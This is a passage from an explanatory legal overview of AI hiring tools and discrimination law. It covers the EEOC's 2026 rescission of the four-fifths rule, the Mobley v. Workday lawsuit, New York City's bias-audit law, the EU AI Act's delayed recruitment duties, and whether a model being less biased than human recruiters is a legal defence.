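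Federal agencies have largely turned against disparate-impact claims. Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) describes a 2025 executive order that directed the EEOC to stop pursuing them. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the 1978 guidelines were unconstitutional because they pressure employers to make decisions based on race. The opinion's main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano*, in which New Haven discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because White candidates had done better. The Supreme Court ruled that this was itself disparate treatment.

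According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, former agency leaders object that the opinion relies on a concurrence that only Justice Scalia signed, and that the majority in *Ricci* had already reconciled the two parts of the statute.

The EEOC sided with the Justice Department and approved a final rule withdrawing the guidelines, according to SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026). TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* reports that the vote was 2–1 on 8 December 2026. The agency's agenda had projected that the rule would take effect in January 2027.

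The vote removes the EEOC's four-fifths rule but leaves the underlying law in place. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and applicants can still sue under it even if the federal government won't sue on their behalf. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) advises employers to keep monitoring for disparate impact because they can still be held liable for it after the guidelines are gone.

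Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software screens applicants for many employers, in 2023. WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026) reports that Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, says the software discriminated against him on all three grounds. *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening* (Hale, 2026) reports that he also says it blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers could consider him. His complaint is therefore about repeated rejection as well as bias.

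In 2024, the judge dismissed Mobley's claim of intentional discrimination but let his disparate-impact claims proceed, on the theory that Workday acts as an agent of the employers. Sellers (2026) reports in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* that a judge again refused to dismiss claims against the company in June 2026. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated.

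The Justice Department's position also affects how employers can correct a model, because the department treats even a neutral-looking change as discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. Setting a lower cutoff for one race would be especially risky, because the 1991 law bans adjusting test scores by race. Stopping a model from changing its answer when the name changes should be safer, since that removes the influence of race.

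### New York City and the European Union

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires an independent bias audit before an employer uses certain automated hiring tools. The auditor calculates the ratios used in the four-fifths rule, and the employer publishes a summary. But the law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply.

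The audits can also miss a great deal. The city's guidance lets a vendor supply data from several employers. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the guidance's worked example seems to combine all the employers' data, which is how the pymetrics disparities disappeared. They also cite research showing that the law has had limited effect because employers decide for themselves whether it covers them.

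The EU's AI Act classifies recruitment tools, such as software that sorts CVs, as high-risk. Developers will have to check their training data for bias, keep records and design the system so that people can oversee it. These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The amendment also widened the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. That could help companies that want to check for racial bias but lack data on race.

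Biased hiring remains illegal during the delay, because the EU's older equality directives ban race and sex discrimination in employment, whether a person or a model makes the decision.

### Being better than people as a defence

None of these laws makes it a defence that people are more biased than the model. US and EU discrimination law both compare the way an employer treats one applicant or group with the way it treats another, so it doesn't matter how a different decision-maker would have treated them. An employer that rejects a woman because of her sex has discriminated even if its former recruiters rejected women for that reason twice as often.

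A good overall result doesn't excuse a biased step. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), an employer used a written test that disproportionately excluded Black candidates, then promoted enough of the Black candidates who passed to make up for it. The Supreme Court held that the Black candidates who failed could still sue. By the same reasoning, an employer probably couldn't defend a biased model by showing that its recruiters later evened out the numbers.

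The comparison with people can still help an employer at the third step of a disparate-impact claim. If the applicant proposes a return to human screening, the employer can answer that its recruiters had a larger gap. The comparison wouldn't help if the applicant instead proposed a corrected version of the same model that worked as well with less disparate impact.
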